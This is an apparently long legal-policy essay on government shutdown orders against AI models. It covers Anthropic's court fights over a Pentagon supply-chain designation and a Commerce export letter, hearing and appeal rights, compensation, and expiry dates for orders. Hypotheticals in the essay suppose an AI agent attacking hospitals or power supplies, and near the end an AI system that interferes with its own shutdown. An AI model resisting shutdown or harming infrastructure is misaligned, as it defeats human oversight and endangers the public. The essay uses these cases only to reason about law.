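The majority held that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a sufficient hearing by promptly telling it of the decision and the reasons, then giving it a fair chance to object. The statute lets officials delay notice when an "urgent national security interest" requires it. MLex's *Anthropic says supply chain risk designation 'fit for decision' on appeal* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the Pentagon to withdraw the designation on 17 April. The Pentagon reaffirmed it on 3 June, 47 days later.

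Judge Karen Henderson dissented only on who counts as a risk under the statute. She read it as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception, which would exclude a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms. Her dissent did not address the question of a hearing.

According to MLex (2026), the Pentagon argued that the two designations involved different processes. That does not fully explain why the rulings differ, because the letter that Lin considered also gave Anthropic thirty days to appeal. Lin's view of the urgency is more convincing, because Hegseth wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with a danger too urgent to allow a few days' notice. The Pentagon's best reply is that it needed time to replace a tool it relied on in active operations and could not let contractors build it into more systems in the meantime.

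On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case. It argued that Hegseth had skipped notice that Congress required and that the ruling gave him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, since it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the other case, the government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

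### What carries over to a shutdown

A government can choose its suppliers, and Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. A shutdown order uses the state's power to regulate everyone, so a company subject to one should have a stronger claim to a hearing than Anthropic did. Anthropic had to show damage to its reputation together with the loss of a legal right. A company forced to switch off its servers and break its contracts could directly show a loss of property, as Ralls did.

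The government would also have a stronger case for acting first in an emergency than it had against Anthropic, because nobody was in immediate danger while the Pentagon and the company argued over contract terms. If a model were attacking hospitals, officials could stop it before hearing from the developer, even under Lin's reasoning.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling would then help the government only if officials promptly explained their decision. Lutnick's June export letter gave no reasons. Commerce might have argued that Anthropic learned the reasons in the talks that followed, but a judge would have had to piece them together from phone calls and meetings.

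The mistake about Claude's controls also matters for shutdowns, because an order addressed to Anthropic will not stop copies running on military systems if Anthropic cannot switch them off. Officials are more likely to learn that a developer lacks this control if they hear from it before or just after issuing an order.

A foreign developer may have no such right. Lin noted that most of the hostile foreign actors Congress had in mind lack due process rights. A developer like DeepSeek would probably have little basis for claiming them if it had no assets or subsidiary in the United States.

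### When the order ends before the case does

The June order was a private letter, and the public learned of it because Anthropic announced it. If the company had quietly withdrawn the two models, its customers would have seen an outage and not known there was an order to challenge.

One customer, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, California, sued. It makes software for lawyers and depends on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and said it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Anthropic did not join the case.

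Legion faced a difficult case because the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the general statute that people use to challenge federal agencies. Legion would have needed to make a constitutional argument or show that Commerce had acted wholly outside its powers.

Lutnick lifted the restrictions a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the suit before a judge decided any of these issues. One of its lawyers, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

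Federal courts decide only live disputes, and a case becomes moot when a ruling would no longer make a practical difference. If the government withdraws its order, the case becomes moot only if the government shows that the challenged conduct is not reasonably likely to recur. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, off its secret no-fly list and declared that it would not relist him based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue because the declaration did not rule out listing him again for the same kind of conduct.

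Legion could have made a similar argument, since Lutnick had expressly kept the option of reimposing the restrictions. But once a small company has its tools back, it has little reason to pay lawyers for a ruling that may help only the next customer. Courts elsewhere have been more willing to rule on orders that have ended. The French ruling on TikTok in New Caledonia and the Canadian rulings on the Emergencies Act came long after the measures had ended.

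An order can also do damage while a case is pending. Two days after filing its D.C. Circuit case, Anthropic asked the judges to suspend its designation as a supply-chain risk until they ruled. They refused on 8 April, although they accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm (Metz, 2026, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the judges also recognised "novel and difficult questions", including what makes a matter urgent enough for shortened procedures.

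The judges agreed to expedite the case but still took 28 days to decide on the suspension and 200 days from filing to judgment. The June export order lasted 18 days, so at that pace it would have ended before the court decided whether to suspend it.

Other judges have been faster. Judge Lin issued an injunction against the Pentagon 17 days after Anthropic sued, and the Supreme Court decided the TikTok case a week after hearing it. But TikTok lost, and in the Anthropic case the government had made its motives unusually plain in public posts.

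### The appeal steps in the AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu's bill would replace these improvised routes with a timetable. If the Secretary of Homeland Security signed a shutdown order at 9 p.m. on a Friday, the company would have until 9 p.m. on Sunday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the model would stay off in the meantime. If the company used the full 48 hours, the Secretary would have until the next Friday to answer. If the Secretary didn't answer by then, the petition would count as refused.

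A week is quick compared with the ninety days the regulator had in *Mallen*, but the bill does not require the order to give reasons, and it gives the company no right to see evidence. The Secretary who signed the order also decides the petition. The report to Congress has no deadline and may come too late to help. The company may therefore have to guess, within its 48 hours, what it must disprove.

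If silence counts as refusal, the company cannot lose months waiting for an answer. An unexplained refusal would also be harder to defend, because American judges generally assess an agency's decision on the reasons it gave at the time. But a court can send a faulty decision back to officials and leave it in force, as Hesai found.

The company then goes to the D.C. Circuit. The 60-day limit in the US House of Representatives text runs from the order, not from the refusal, so the company has 53 days left. The bill does not require it to petition the Secretary first, and it could ask the judges to suspend the order that same Friday night. Under the bill, a petition to the Secretary "does not stay" the order, but the court keeps its own power to suspend it.

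Asking the agency to reconsider while also petitioning the court could cause trouble, because the D.C. Circuit has generally treated a decision as not yet final for a party that has requested reconsideration. A petition filed during that week might be premature, and the company would then have to file again after the agency refused. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it had to argue that its April request to the Pentagon did not affect the court's jurisdiction. It filed a second, protective petition after the Pentagon's June decision (Foretek 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The bill could settle in one sentence whether a company may pursue both routes at once.

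The bill's most serious weakness is that it sets no deadline for the judges. The Secretary's five-day deadline matters little if the court takes 200 days. Judges who refused to interfere with military purchasing would probably be at least as reluctant to restart a model that the Secretary had called dangerous.

Companies would get a hearing before paying a fine, but not before a shutdown. A company might consider disobeying a shutdown order so that it could argue its case at the penalty stage. Fines of up to $20 million a day could reach $500 million after 25 days, which equals the yearly revenue at which the bill starts to apply.

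### Customers and data centre owners

A hospital that depends on the model cannot appeal under the American bill, and the owner of the data centre where the model runs can do so only if it is itself the target of the order.

They could try suing in an ordinary federal court. The bill does not expressly bar such suits, whereas the procurement statute in the D.C. Circuit case bars any other review. But in *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984) the Supreme Court refused to let consumers challenge federal milk price rules, because Congress had given a right of review to dairy businesses but not to consumers. A court could read Lieu's bill the same way.

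Customers also have a weak claim to a hearing under the Constitution. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government stopped funding care at a nursing home, and its elderly residents faced a move. The Supreme Court held that they had no right to a hearing because the decision was directed at the home and affected them only indirectly. Users of a model are in a similar position. Their better argument is free speech. TikTok's users were able to sue on that ground alongside the company in 2024, though they lost.

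A data centre owner has a much stronger claim if the government orders it directly to cut a tenant's power, because the order takes away the use of the owner's property. If the order goes to the developer instead, the owner only loses rent.

British law would give more people access to a court. Anyone with a "sufficient interest" can seek judicial review of a minister's decision, normally within three months, so a hospital cut off by a shutdown could bring a case itself. The High Court can hear urgent applications within hours. It would mainly consider whether the decision was lawful and rational, not whether it was right.

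Under Sobel's amendment, NC12, the High Court could also have changed the requirements that ministers imposed when enforcing a shutdown direction. For example, a judge could have replaced a requirement to close a building with one to isolate a single tenant's servers. But this power did not expressly cover the initial shutdown direction, where it would be most useful.

Secret intelligence would be a problem in Britain too. The High Court can exclude the operator and its lawyers from part of a national security case, while a security-cleared special advocate argues for the operator. That is more than Ralls was entitled to for classified evidence. But after seeing the secret material, the advocate generally cannot discuss it with the operator, even though the operator's engineers might be needed to explain why a technical claim was wrong.

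## Compensation for those an order harms

A lawful shutdown order can bankrupt a business that did nothing wrong. Courts seldom make the state pay compensation, and in most of the exceptions officials took over property or let someone else occupy it.

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation". If officials seize or occupy property, which lawyers call a physical taking, the government normally has to pay, whatever its reasons. If officials only restrict how an owner uses its property, courts usually apply a test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), under which owners rarely win. The test weighs the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action.

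The difference between taking property and restricting its use can seem arbitrary. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it required them to hand over, although a limit on sales could have cost them just as much without being a physical taking. By that logic, the government would have to pay for a developer's servers if it seized them for its own use. If it instead ordered the developer to stop serving customers, a court would apply the three-factor test for restrictions on use.

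### Destruction out of necessity

On 31 December 1941, as Japanese troops entered Manila, US Army engineers destroyed the oil companies' depots there. After the war the government paid for the fuel and vehicles that the Army had used or destroyed, but not for the depots. The companies sued, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them by seven votes to two in *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* (1952). The majority reasoned that the Army had destroyed the depots to keep them from the enemy and had not taken them for its own use. It compared this to pulling down a few houses to stop a fire from spreading through a town, which an old common law rule let governments do without paying.

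Justice William Douglas, dissenting, saw no difference between the depots and the food and animals an army requisitions. The depots were not a nuisance, and the Army had sacrificed them to help win the war. In such cases, Douglas wrote, "the public purse, rather than the individual, should bear the loss". Britain's House of Lords similarly held in 1964 that the Crown owed the Burmah Oil Company compensation for installations that British forces had destroyed in 1942 for the same reason. Parliament then retroactively cancelled the right to payment with the War Damage Act 1965.

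*Caltex* would help a government defend against a compensation claim if it disabled servers because an AI agent was using them to attack hospitals. This would be so even if the servers' owner was blameless, because houses destroyed to stop a fire from spreading were harmless too. In 2023, a federal appeals court similarly held that the Takings Clause did not entitle Vicki Baker to compensation after police in Texas wrecked her house while pursuing an armed fugitive who had hidden there. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, but two justices called the question important and unsettled.

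The rule covers only what the emergency requires. In the invented Tern case, the minister could not easily argue that stopping one model required shutting down the whole data centre hall, including the payroll firm.

### Covid closures

Michigan's governor closed gyms for about six months in 2020. One gym accepted that the closure was prudent and lawful, but argued that the state should compensate it. The Michigan Court of Appeals ruled against the gym in *The Gym 24/7 Fitness LLC v. State of Michigan* (2022). The court listed 17 earlier rulings against closed businesses and knew of none in their favour.

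The state had not occupied the gym, so there was no physical taking. The gym could reopen, so it had not lost all its value. The Supreme Court had refused to treat even a 32-month building ban around Lake Tahoe as an automatic taking. Under the three factors, the judges gave little weight to the short-lived loss and great weight to stopping a deadly disease. They added that just compensation generally covers lost market value, not lost profits.

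The Michigan Supreme Court voted five to two to let the ruling stand, according to CBS News' *Michigan Supreme Court says businesses can't get state compensation over COVID closures*. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025.

The export order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a claim based on it would be weaker than the gym's on duration. It might be stronger on the character of the government's action, because Anthropic disputed the danger from the start. In the gym case, the trial judge noticed that Michigan offered no evidence for keeping gyms closed after casinos reopened, but the appeal judges could disregard the lack of evidence because the gym had conceded the point.

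### The eviction moratorium

Landlords had more success seeking compensation for the CDC's ban on evictions, which the Supreme Court ended in 2021. The government argued that it owed them nothing because the CDC had never had the power to impose the ban. A trial judge agreed, but the Federal Circuit reversed that decision by two votes to one in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024).

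The majority held that an unlawful act is still "chargeable to the government" if officials acted within their normal duties and in good faith, and Congress had not explicitly forbidden the act. Otherwise, the judges pointed out, officials could occupy someone's property, resist removal for months and then refuse to pay because they had no right to be there. The majority also held that the landlords had a valid claim for a physical taking, since the CDC had forced them to house tenants who did not pay.

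The full court refused to rehear the case in June 2025 by seven votes to three, and the government let the deadline for going to the Supreme Court pass that November (Poist 2025, *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win*). The two sides then began settlement talks. The case now covers 2,633 claims, and a lawyer for the landlords told Multifamily Dive that the government would probably pay about $1 billion. The landlords once sought $26 billion. Tenants' advocates object that landlords have already benefited from $46.5 billion in federal rental aid (Casey 2026, *Landlords want $1.5 billion bailout from federal government over lost pandemic payments*).

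Other courts have been less receptive. A federal judge in Seattle threw out a similar claim over state and city eviction bans, according to Law360's *Wash. Landlords' COVID-19 Eviction Moratorium Suit Tossed*. The Supreme Court has declined to resolve the conflict.

Under *Darby*, the government could still owe compensation to those who lost money in June 2026 if Commerce Secretary Lutnick misread export law in good faith. But it is usually not liable when the law explicitly prohibits what it did, and one of the provisions Lutnick cited expressly bars controls on "informational materials". Customers who proved that the two models were informational materials would therefore strengthen their case that the order was illegal but weaken their claim for money.

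Most shutdown orders would not be physical takings under *Darby*, because they do not force an owner to house anyone, but an order to preserve evidence might be. If a developer went bankrupt and officials told the data centre to keep its servers in place for a year, the data centre's owner would be much like a landlord whose tenant had stopped paying.

### A dangerous system and a safe neighbour

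The closest American precedent for suspending an AI model may be a dispute over two wells in Ohio, where a company was injecting waste from oil and gas drilling. The state suspended both wells in 2014 after two small earthquakes nearby. Officials soon cleared one to restart but kept the other shut for nearly seven years. The company claimed to have lost more than $13.2 million, though a lower court put the loss at no more than $359,573.

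In *State ex rel. AWMS Water Solutions, L.L.C. v. Mertz* (2026), the Supreme Court of Ohio ruled unanimously that the state owed nothing to a company whose operations it had suspended over earthquake risk. The state did not have to wait for a catastrophic earthquake before protecting the public. The company had also warned its investors that earthquakes could lead to a suspension, and it had drilled without testing for faults.

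A developer whose model breaks into computers would face two arguments against compensation. If it has published warnings that its models could help hackers, it can hardly claim that a suspension was unforeseeable. And the government would not have to pay even for a permanent ban that destroyed all of a property's value if ordinary nuisance law already prohibited the harmful use.

A safe data centre next door is more like the well that officials cleared. The state can reasonably close both data centres while it finds out which one is causing the harm, and the Ohio company received nothing for the weeks its safe well stood idle. Once the state knows, it has little public safety argument for keeping the safe one closed. The owner can also argue that renting space to a payroll firm did not suggest a risk of closure.

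### Fair balance in Europe

Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights distinguishes taking property from controlling its use. A state that takes ownership must normally pay an amount reasonably related to the property's value. A state that controls use has no automatic duty to pay, but it must strike a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's rights. In deciding whether the owner has had to bear an excessive burden, judges consider whether compensation was available.

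Stockholm kept two properties under threat of compulsory purchase, one of them for 23 years, and banned building on them, but never bought either. In *Sporrong and Lönnroth v. Sweden* (1982), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Sweden because the owners could neither seek a shorter time limit nor claim compensation. A minister who closes a data centre "until further notice", with no review or compensation, would be open to the same criticism, although a closure of a few days would burden the owner far less.

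Businesses that seek compensation for a season's lost income usually fail. In 2008 Ireland temporarily stopped a company from collecting young mussels in a harbour because the state had not done the environmental checks that EU law required. As a result, the company had few mussels to sell two years later. In *O'Sullivan McCarthy Mussel Development Ltd v. Ireland* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the company's property rights, partly because a commercial operator should have known that the rules might affect its business.

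An owner's conduct can also affect compensation. In a 2019 case against Belgium, the same court accepted that a farming company should receive nothing for 253 cattle slaughtered because of disease, since it had broken animal health rules. A developer that skipped required safety tests would risk the same outcome.

### Foreign owners and the plea of necessity

A foreign company may also be able to claim compensation before an international tribunal, because many states have signed investment treaties that allow such claims. The state can plead necessity in its defense under customary international law. It must then show that its action was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and that it did not contribute to the crisis.

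Two American investors in Argentina's gas industry, CMS and LG&E, tested that defence. Argentina had let gas companies calculate their prices in dollars. During the economic collapse of 2001–2002, it converted the prices at one peso to the dollar and froze them, just before the peso lost about two thirds of its value. Both investors sued under the same treaty, which allowed measures "necessary" for public order or essential security.

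The *CMS* tribunal rejected Argentina's defence in 2005 and awarded about $133 million. It found that Argentina had other options and that its own policies had contributed substantially to the crisis. In 2006 the *LG&E* tribunal excused Argentina for the period from December 2001 to April 2003, and it later awarded about $57 million for losses outside those dates.

The two cases had nearly the same facts, and one arbitrator, Francisco Rezek, sat on both tribunals. The tribunals differed mainly in how they interpreted the treaty's exception. The *CMS* tribunal held that it applied only if Argentina met the strict customary test. The *LG&E* tribunal applied the exception on its own terms, and left it to the investors to prove that Argentina had caused the crisis. A review committee later criticised the legal reasoning in *CMS* but had no power to correct it, so the award stood.

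A government that closed a foreign-owned data centre could not reliably predict which approach a tribunal would take. Under the *CMS* approach, it might lose if it could have isolated one customer's servers instead, or if it had ignored earlier warnings about the model. Under the *LG&E* approach, it would probably owe nothing for losses during the emergency, but would have to compensate the owner if the closure continued afterwards. A foreign customer that only bought access to the model would usually have no claim, because it had not invested in the country.

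### The developer, the data centre owner and the customer

Suppose that in the Tern case the electricity company locks the intruder out by Sunday night, but the minister keeps the hall shut down for another twenty days. The hall normally earns $30,000 a day in rent, and the tenants stop paying.

Tern's case is weakest for the first weekend, because someone was using its model to attack the electricity supply. Its position improves once the attack is over and it can show that the intruder's account is closed. It would still be asking mainly for lost profits, which courts are reluctant to award.

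The payroll firm is blameless, but its claim is weak in American law because the government took nothing from it directly. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steel company's entire output during the First World War, which left a customer with a valuable contract it could not use. The Supreme Court held that the government had frustrated the contract but had not taken it. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June order, would have faced the same rule if it had claimed its losses. Customers can try suing the developer, but supply contracts often excuse failures that a government order causes.

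The data centre owner has the best claim of the three. The minister directly ordered it to stop using its property, and the danger came from somebody else's software. Its loss is also easy to measure, because American courts usually value a temporary taking by the property's rent. The government could plead necessity for the first two days, when the owner lost $60,000, but would struggle to justify the next twenty, when the owner lost another $600,000. An American court might still refuse compensation for so short a closure, as happened with the gyms. In Europe, the owner could argue that the minister had upset the fair balance by keeping a harmless building closed for no reason. In Britain, Sobel's amendment would expressly have offered the owner compensation only if ministers had used its enforcement powers.

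### Whether compensation improves decisions

One argument for compensation is that it encourages developers to be honest about flaws in their own models, since reporting a flaw may lead to an order to withdraw the model. Governments face the same problem with animal disease. The US Department of Agriculture pays poultry farmers for birds it orders them to destroy because of avian flu, but not for birds that have already died of it, so a farmer who hides an outbreak loses money. Courts have given companies almost the opposite incentive, since the Ohio judges treated a company's frank warning to investors as evidence against it.

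Compensation may also restrain officials. If the ministry had to cover the rent for the whole hall, it would have a reason to ask which racks belonged to Tern and restore power to the others on Monday.

One argument against compensation is that the prospect of a large bill could make officials hesitate when they need to act. The majority in *Caltex* cited an old account of the Great Fire of London in 1666, in which the Lord Mayor refused to pull down forty wooden houses for fear of being sued, and half the city burned. The dissenting judge in *Darby* warned of liability above $50 billion. Developers could also become careless if they knew the state would cover their losses from a dangerous product.

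The Lord Mayor, however, feared having to pay personally. A law can protect officials from personal claims and still let owners recover compensation from the state. In the United States, a central Treasury fund generally pays court awards against the federal government, years later. That should make officials less afraid to act, but it also makes compensation less of a restraint on the department that gave the order.

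Full compensation could make developers careless, which is a good reason not to pay a developer in full when its own model caused the emergency. That reason does not apply to the data centre owner or the payroll firm, who could not have made the model safer. Compensating them would cost little if officials kept the order narrow, but it would not encourage developers to report flaws. A legislature that wanted early warnings would also have to offer developers an incentive to come forward, such as part of the revenue they lost while repairing a fault they had reported before anyone exploited it.

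## Time limits and renewals

A business that can survive a weekend without an AI model may not survive six months. Legislators have three ways to keep an emergency measure from outlasting the emergency: a sunset clause on the law, an expiry date for the order, and a duty to review. A law with a sunset clause or an order with an expiry date lapses if nobody acts. A duty to review only requires officials to reconsider a measure by a certain date, and the measure continues unless they decide to end it.

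Restrictions can remain in effect after the law that authorized them expires. The Export Administration Act of 1979 had an end date and lapsed in August 2001. President George W. Bush declared a national emergency that month to keep the export regulations in force under IEEPA, the 1977 emergency powers law. Companies had to keep obeying them for 17 years, until Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018. Lutnick relied on a later version of the same regulations in June 2026.

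The Brennan Center's table *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists five earlier emergencies that presidents declared between 1983 and 1994 to keep the export regulations in force. President Trump renewed Bush's emergency in August 2025, seven years after Congress had passed a replacement for the lapsed export law.

### National emergencies

In 1973 a Senate investigation found that four national emergencies were still formally in effect, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A president who declares an emergency under the Act can use special powers that Congress has written into many other statutes, including the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the 90 days before the anniversary. The Act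 also requires each house of Congress to consider every six months whether to end the emergency.

The oldest emergency still in force dates from November 1979, when President Carter froze Iranian government property during the hostage crisis. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency (Little, 2025). The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the number now in force at 48. There were 30 in February 2019 (Aftergood, 2019).

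Renewing an emergency takes little effort. In 2024, the President continued the emergency over the attacks of 11 September 2001 on the grounds that "the terrorist threat continues", according to the notice reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*.

Presidents can miss the renewal deadline without much consequence. President Obama renewed the 1995 Iran emergency a week before he left office in January 2017, but President Trump did not renew it until 12 March 2018, when it had technically lapsed for two months, according to the Brennan Center. The center also found no sign that any president had ever renewed or ended another Iran emergency, from 1980.

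In 1983, the Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* took away Congress's easiest way to end an emergency, a vote that did not go to the president. The case was about immigration. A judge had let Jagdish Chadha stay in the United States after he overstayed a student visa, and the House of Representatives reversed that decision by a vote, as immigration law then allowed. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and sending it to the president to sign or veto.

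The 1976 Act originally let Congress end an emergency by a resolution of both houses that never went to the president. After *Chadha* cast doubt on that procedure, Congress amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which a president can veto. Ending an emergency over the president's objection now takes two thirds of each house instead of a simple majority.

Each house must consider a vote on ending an emergency every six months, but neither held one until 2019. That year both houses voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared over the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override the veto. Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, but President Biden had already planned to end it the following month.

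Congress could get around *Chadha* by requiring its approval for an emergency to continue. Senator Mike Lee's ARTICLE ONE Act, first introduced in 2019 but not passed, would have ended each new emergency after 30 days unless Congress passed a resolution approving it. The president would have no reason to veto that resolution, and Congress could end an emergency by doing nothing.

### Seven orders for one power station

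Energy Secretary Chris Wright's orders to power stations under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act run for much shorter periods. Since 2015 the section has limited any order that may conflict with environmental rules to 90 days, but the department can renew such an order for as long as it considers renewal necessary. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the department may be able to reissue its 90-day orders indefinitely. Orders without such a conflict have no fixed limit.

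On 23 May 2025, Wright ordered J.H. Campbell, the Michigan coal plant in the D.C. Circuit case, to stay open for 90 days. He has since renewed the order six times, for a total of 630 days. He signed the sixth renewal on 13 November 2026, and it runs to 12 February 2027, according to Planet Detroit's *Federal energy officials order Campbell coal plant to keep running through February* (2026).

The department has used the same method elsewhere. POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* counted 43 orders and extensions between May 2025 and early April 2026, including those for heat waves and storms. At that point the department was keeping six power stations open past their planned closing dates.

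Each renewal costs money. Campbell's owner reported costs of more than $248 million by June 2026, or $642,000 a day, according to Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Loses First Court Case Challenging DOE Orders for Coal Plants* (2026). Earthjustice represented some of the challengers, but the figures come from the company's filings.

The 90-day limit also made the orders hard to challenge. The first one expired in August 2025, but the D.C. Circuit did not hear the case until May 2026. The expiration would normally have made the case moot. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed* explains that both sides asked the judges to decide it anyway, under an exception for disputes that are likely to recur but end too quickly for a court to decide them. The government asked the judges, if it lost, to leave the order in place while officials gathered more evidence, even though it had already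 expired.

Opponents had to contest each renewal. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, filed a request of more than ninety pages asking the department to reconsider the fifth order.

On 11 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit limited the section to urgent shortages and set aside the first order, which had expired thirteen months earlier. Wright signed the seventh order two months after the ruling. The department said that it disagreed with the ruling and had asked the full court to rehear the case (Daly, 2026, *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*). *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision* (Howland, 2026) reported on 8 December that the court had refused to overturn the ruling.

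The 90-day limit had some effect, because Wright had to sign a new finding of emergency seven times and each one gave opponents something to challenge. But he still kept a plant open for well over a year with a power that, on the court's reading, he never had. A short time limit protects people only if a judge can rule before the next renewal, or if the ruling on one order also settles the next.

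An earlier series of renewals was easier to justify because the emergency had a clear end point. From June 2017 to March 2019, also 630 days, the department let two coal-fired units in Virginia exceed mercury limits when the grid needed them, while it waited for a utility to finish a transmission line. Wright's case for Campbell rests on growing demand and the loss of older power stations across the Midwest, which could go on for decades.

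A House bill would apply the 90-day expiry to every section 202(c) order and restrict the power to emergencies that exist already or will begin within six months. A Senate bill would make the department consider the cost to electricity customers before each extension. Neither would limit the number of renewals outright.

### British and European limits

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations that override almost any other law. Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. The regulations then lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and Parliament can amend them or end them early. Even approved regulations lapse 30 days after ministers made them. Ministers can then make new ones, which also need Parliament's approval.

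The weakness of such a strict law is that governments may avoid using it. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, ministers relied instead on older public health powers and a new Coronavirus Act. Parliament often voted on the lockdown rules weeks after they took effect.

European data protection law uses an outside body to check urgent measures. Normally the authority in the country where a company has its European headquarters leads a case and consults the others. Article 66 of the General Data Protection Regulation lets another national authority act alone in urgent cases, but only on its own territory and for at most three months. If it wants lasting measures, it can ask the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, for an urgent decision, which is due within two weeks.

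Two cases against Facebook's owner had opposite results. In May 2021 the Hamburg authority barred Facebook from using WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes for three months. The Board found too little evidence of urgency to order final measures, so the ban expired. In July 2023 Norway's authority imposed a three-month ban on advertising based on tracking people's behaviour on Facebook and Instagram. A week before it expired, the Board decided to extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area. Each authority had to convince regulators who had not been involved in imposing its ban.

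Article 36 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers crises that seriously threaten public security or public health. The European Commission can require online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess whether their services contribute to the threat and to take measures against it. The Commission's decision can last up to three months, and it can extend that by no more than another three. The initial decision and any extension both require a recommendation from a board of national regulators. The article does not cover AI models as such, and it is a weak basis for ordering a shutdown because the platform chooses the particular measures.

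Of these laws, only the Digital Services Act caps the length of both the first period and an extension, although Article 36 does not expressly prevent the Commission from starting again with a new decision.

### What the limits would mean for an AI order

Lutnick's June 2026 letter to Anthropic had no end date and lasted only 18 days because he chose to withdraw it. The table gives the date the letter would have lapsed under each of these limits. The British date is calculated as if a minister had put the measure before Parliament the following Monday.

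| Limit | Who can extend it | When the June letter would have lapsed |
|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act: one year | The president alone, any number of times | 12 June 2027 |
| Section 202(c): 90 days | The Energy Secretary alone, any number of times | 10 September 2026 |
| Civil Contingencies Act: seven days without approval, 30 with it | Ministers, with a new vote in Parliament | 21 June or 11 July 2026 |
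| GDPR, Article 66: three months | The European Data Protection Board can order lasting measures | 12 September 2026 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 36: three months | The Commission, on a board's recommendation, for up to three more | 12 September 2026 |

Only the British requirement for a vote could have ended the order sooner than Lutnick did. A three-month limit that is useful for a coal plant would do almost nothing for an AI company, because its customers could move to a competitor in an afternoon.

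American courts use a shorter limit for their own urgent orders. A federal judge who issues a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side can make it last at most 14 days, and can normally extend it only once, for good cause. A 14-day limit on Lutnick's letter would have expired on 26 June, the day he partly relaxed the order but left Fable 5 blocked. To keep it blocked, he would have needed to make a new decision and, if the law required it, explain why Fable 5 was still too dangerous.

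A fixed end date would also have changed the negotiations. Because the order was open-ended, Anthropic had a strong incentive to accept whatever commitments the department wanted. It might have conceded less if it had only 14 days to wait. Whether that would have been better depends on who was right about the jailbreak. If officials were right that it was a serious danger, the open-ended order produced a better filter and closer testing. If they were wrong, it let them obtain promises that no statute entitled them to.

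Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor Sobel's NC12 sets an end date for an order. The US House text of the Act also provides no procedure for asking officials to lift an order that they no longer need. If an order took effect on 12 June and the company needed until September to repair the fault, it would by then have missed both the 48-hour deadline for reconsideration and the 60-day deadline for going to court. The company could write to the Secretary, or argue in court that a refusal to lift the order is itself a decision it can challenge, but the bill guarantees neither route. An order that expired would solve this, because each renewal would be a new order with new deadlines for an appeal.

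The bill requires a yearly review of its definitions and technical rules, but not of orders already in force.

NC12 and the Civil Contingencies Act both set a seven-day deadline, but NC12's applies only to the minister's report, and the shutdown would continue without Parliament's approval.

The main objection to an expiry date is that the order could lapse while the model is still dangerous. If an AI system had interfered with its own shutdown, it would be reckless to let it restart because an official forgot to sign a renewal, and the Iran lapse of 2018 suggests that officials do forget. But the developer would know how dangerous the model was and would rarely want to restart it. A law could reduce the remaining risk by requiring the developer to give a few days' notice before a restart. It could also link each renewal to a specific unfinished task, such as a repair or a test, as the department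 did with the transmission line in Virginia.

Frequent renewals take up officials' time and can become a formality. An official who expects to renew an order every 14 days may copy the previous reasons, much as presidents do each year. This is a good reason to require someone other than the original decision-maker to approve the second or third renewal.

### For and against a sunset clause

A sunset clause on the law itself addresses a different worry, that Congress or Parliament will design the emergency power badly. Legislators would have very little experience of AI shutdowns, and some details of the law will quickly become outdated. For example, the American bill's $100 million threshold could miss dangerous models once training becomes cheaper. Officials could adjust the definition each year, but only Congress could rewrite the emergency power.

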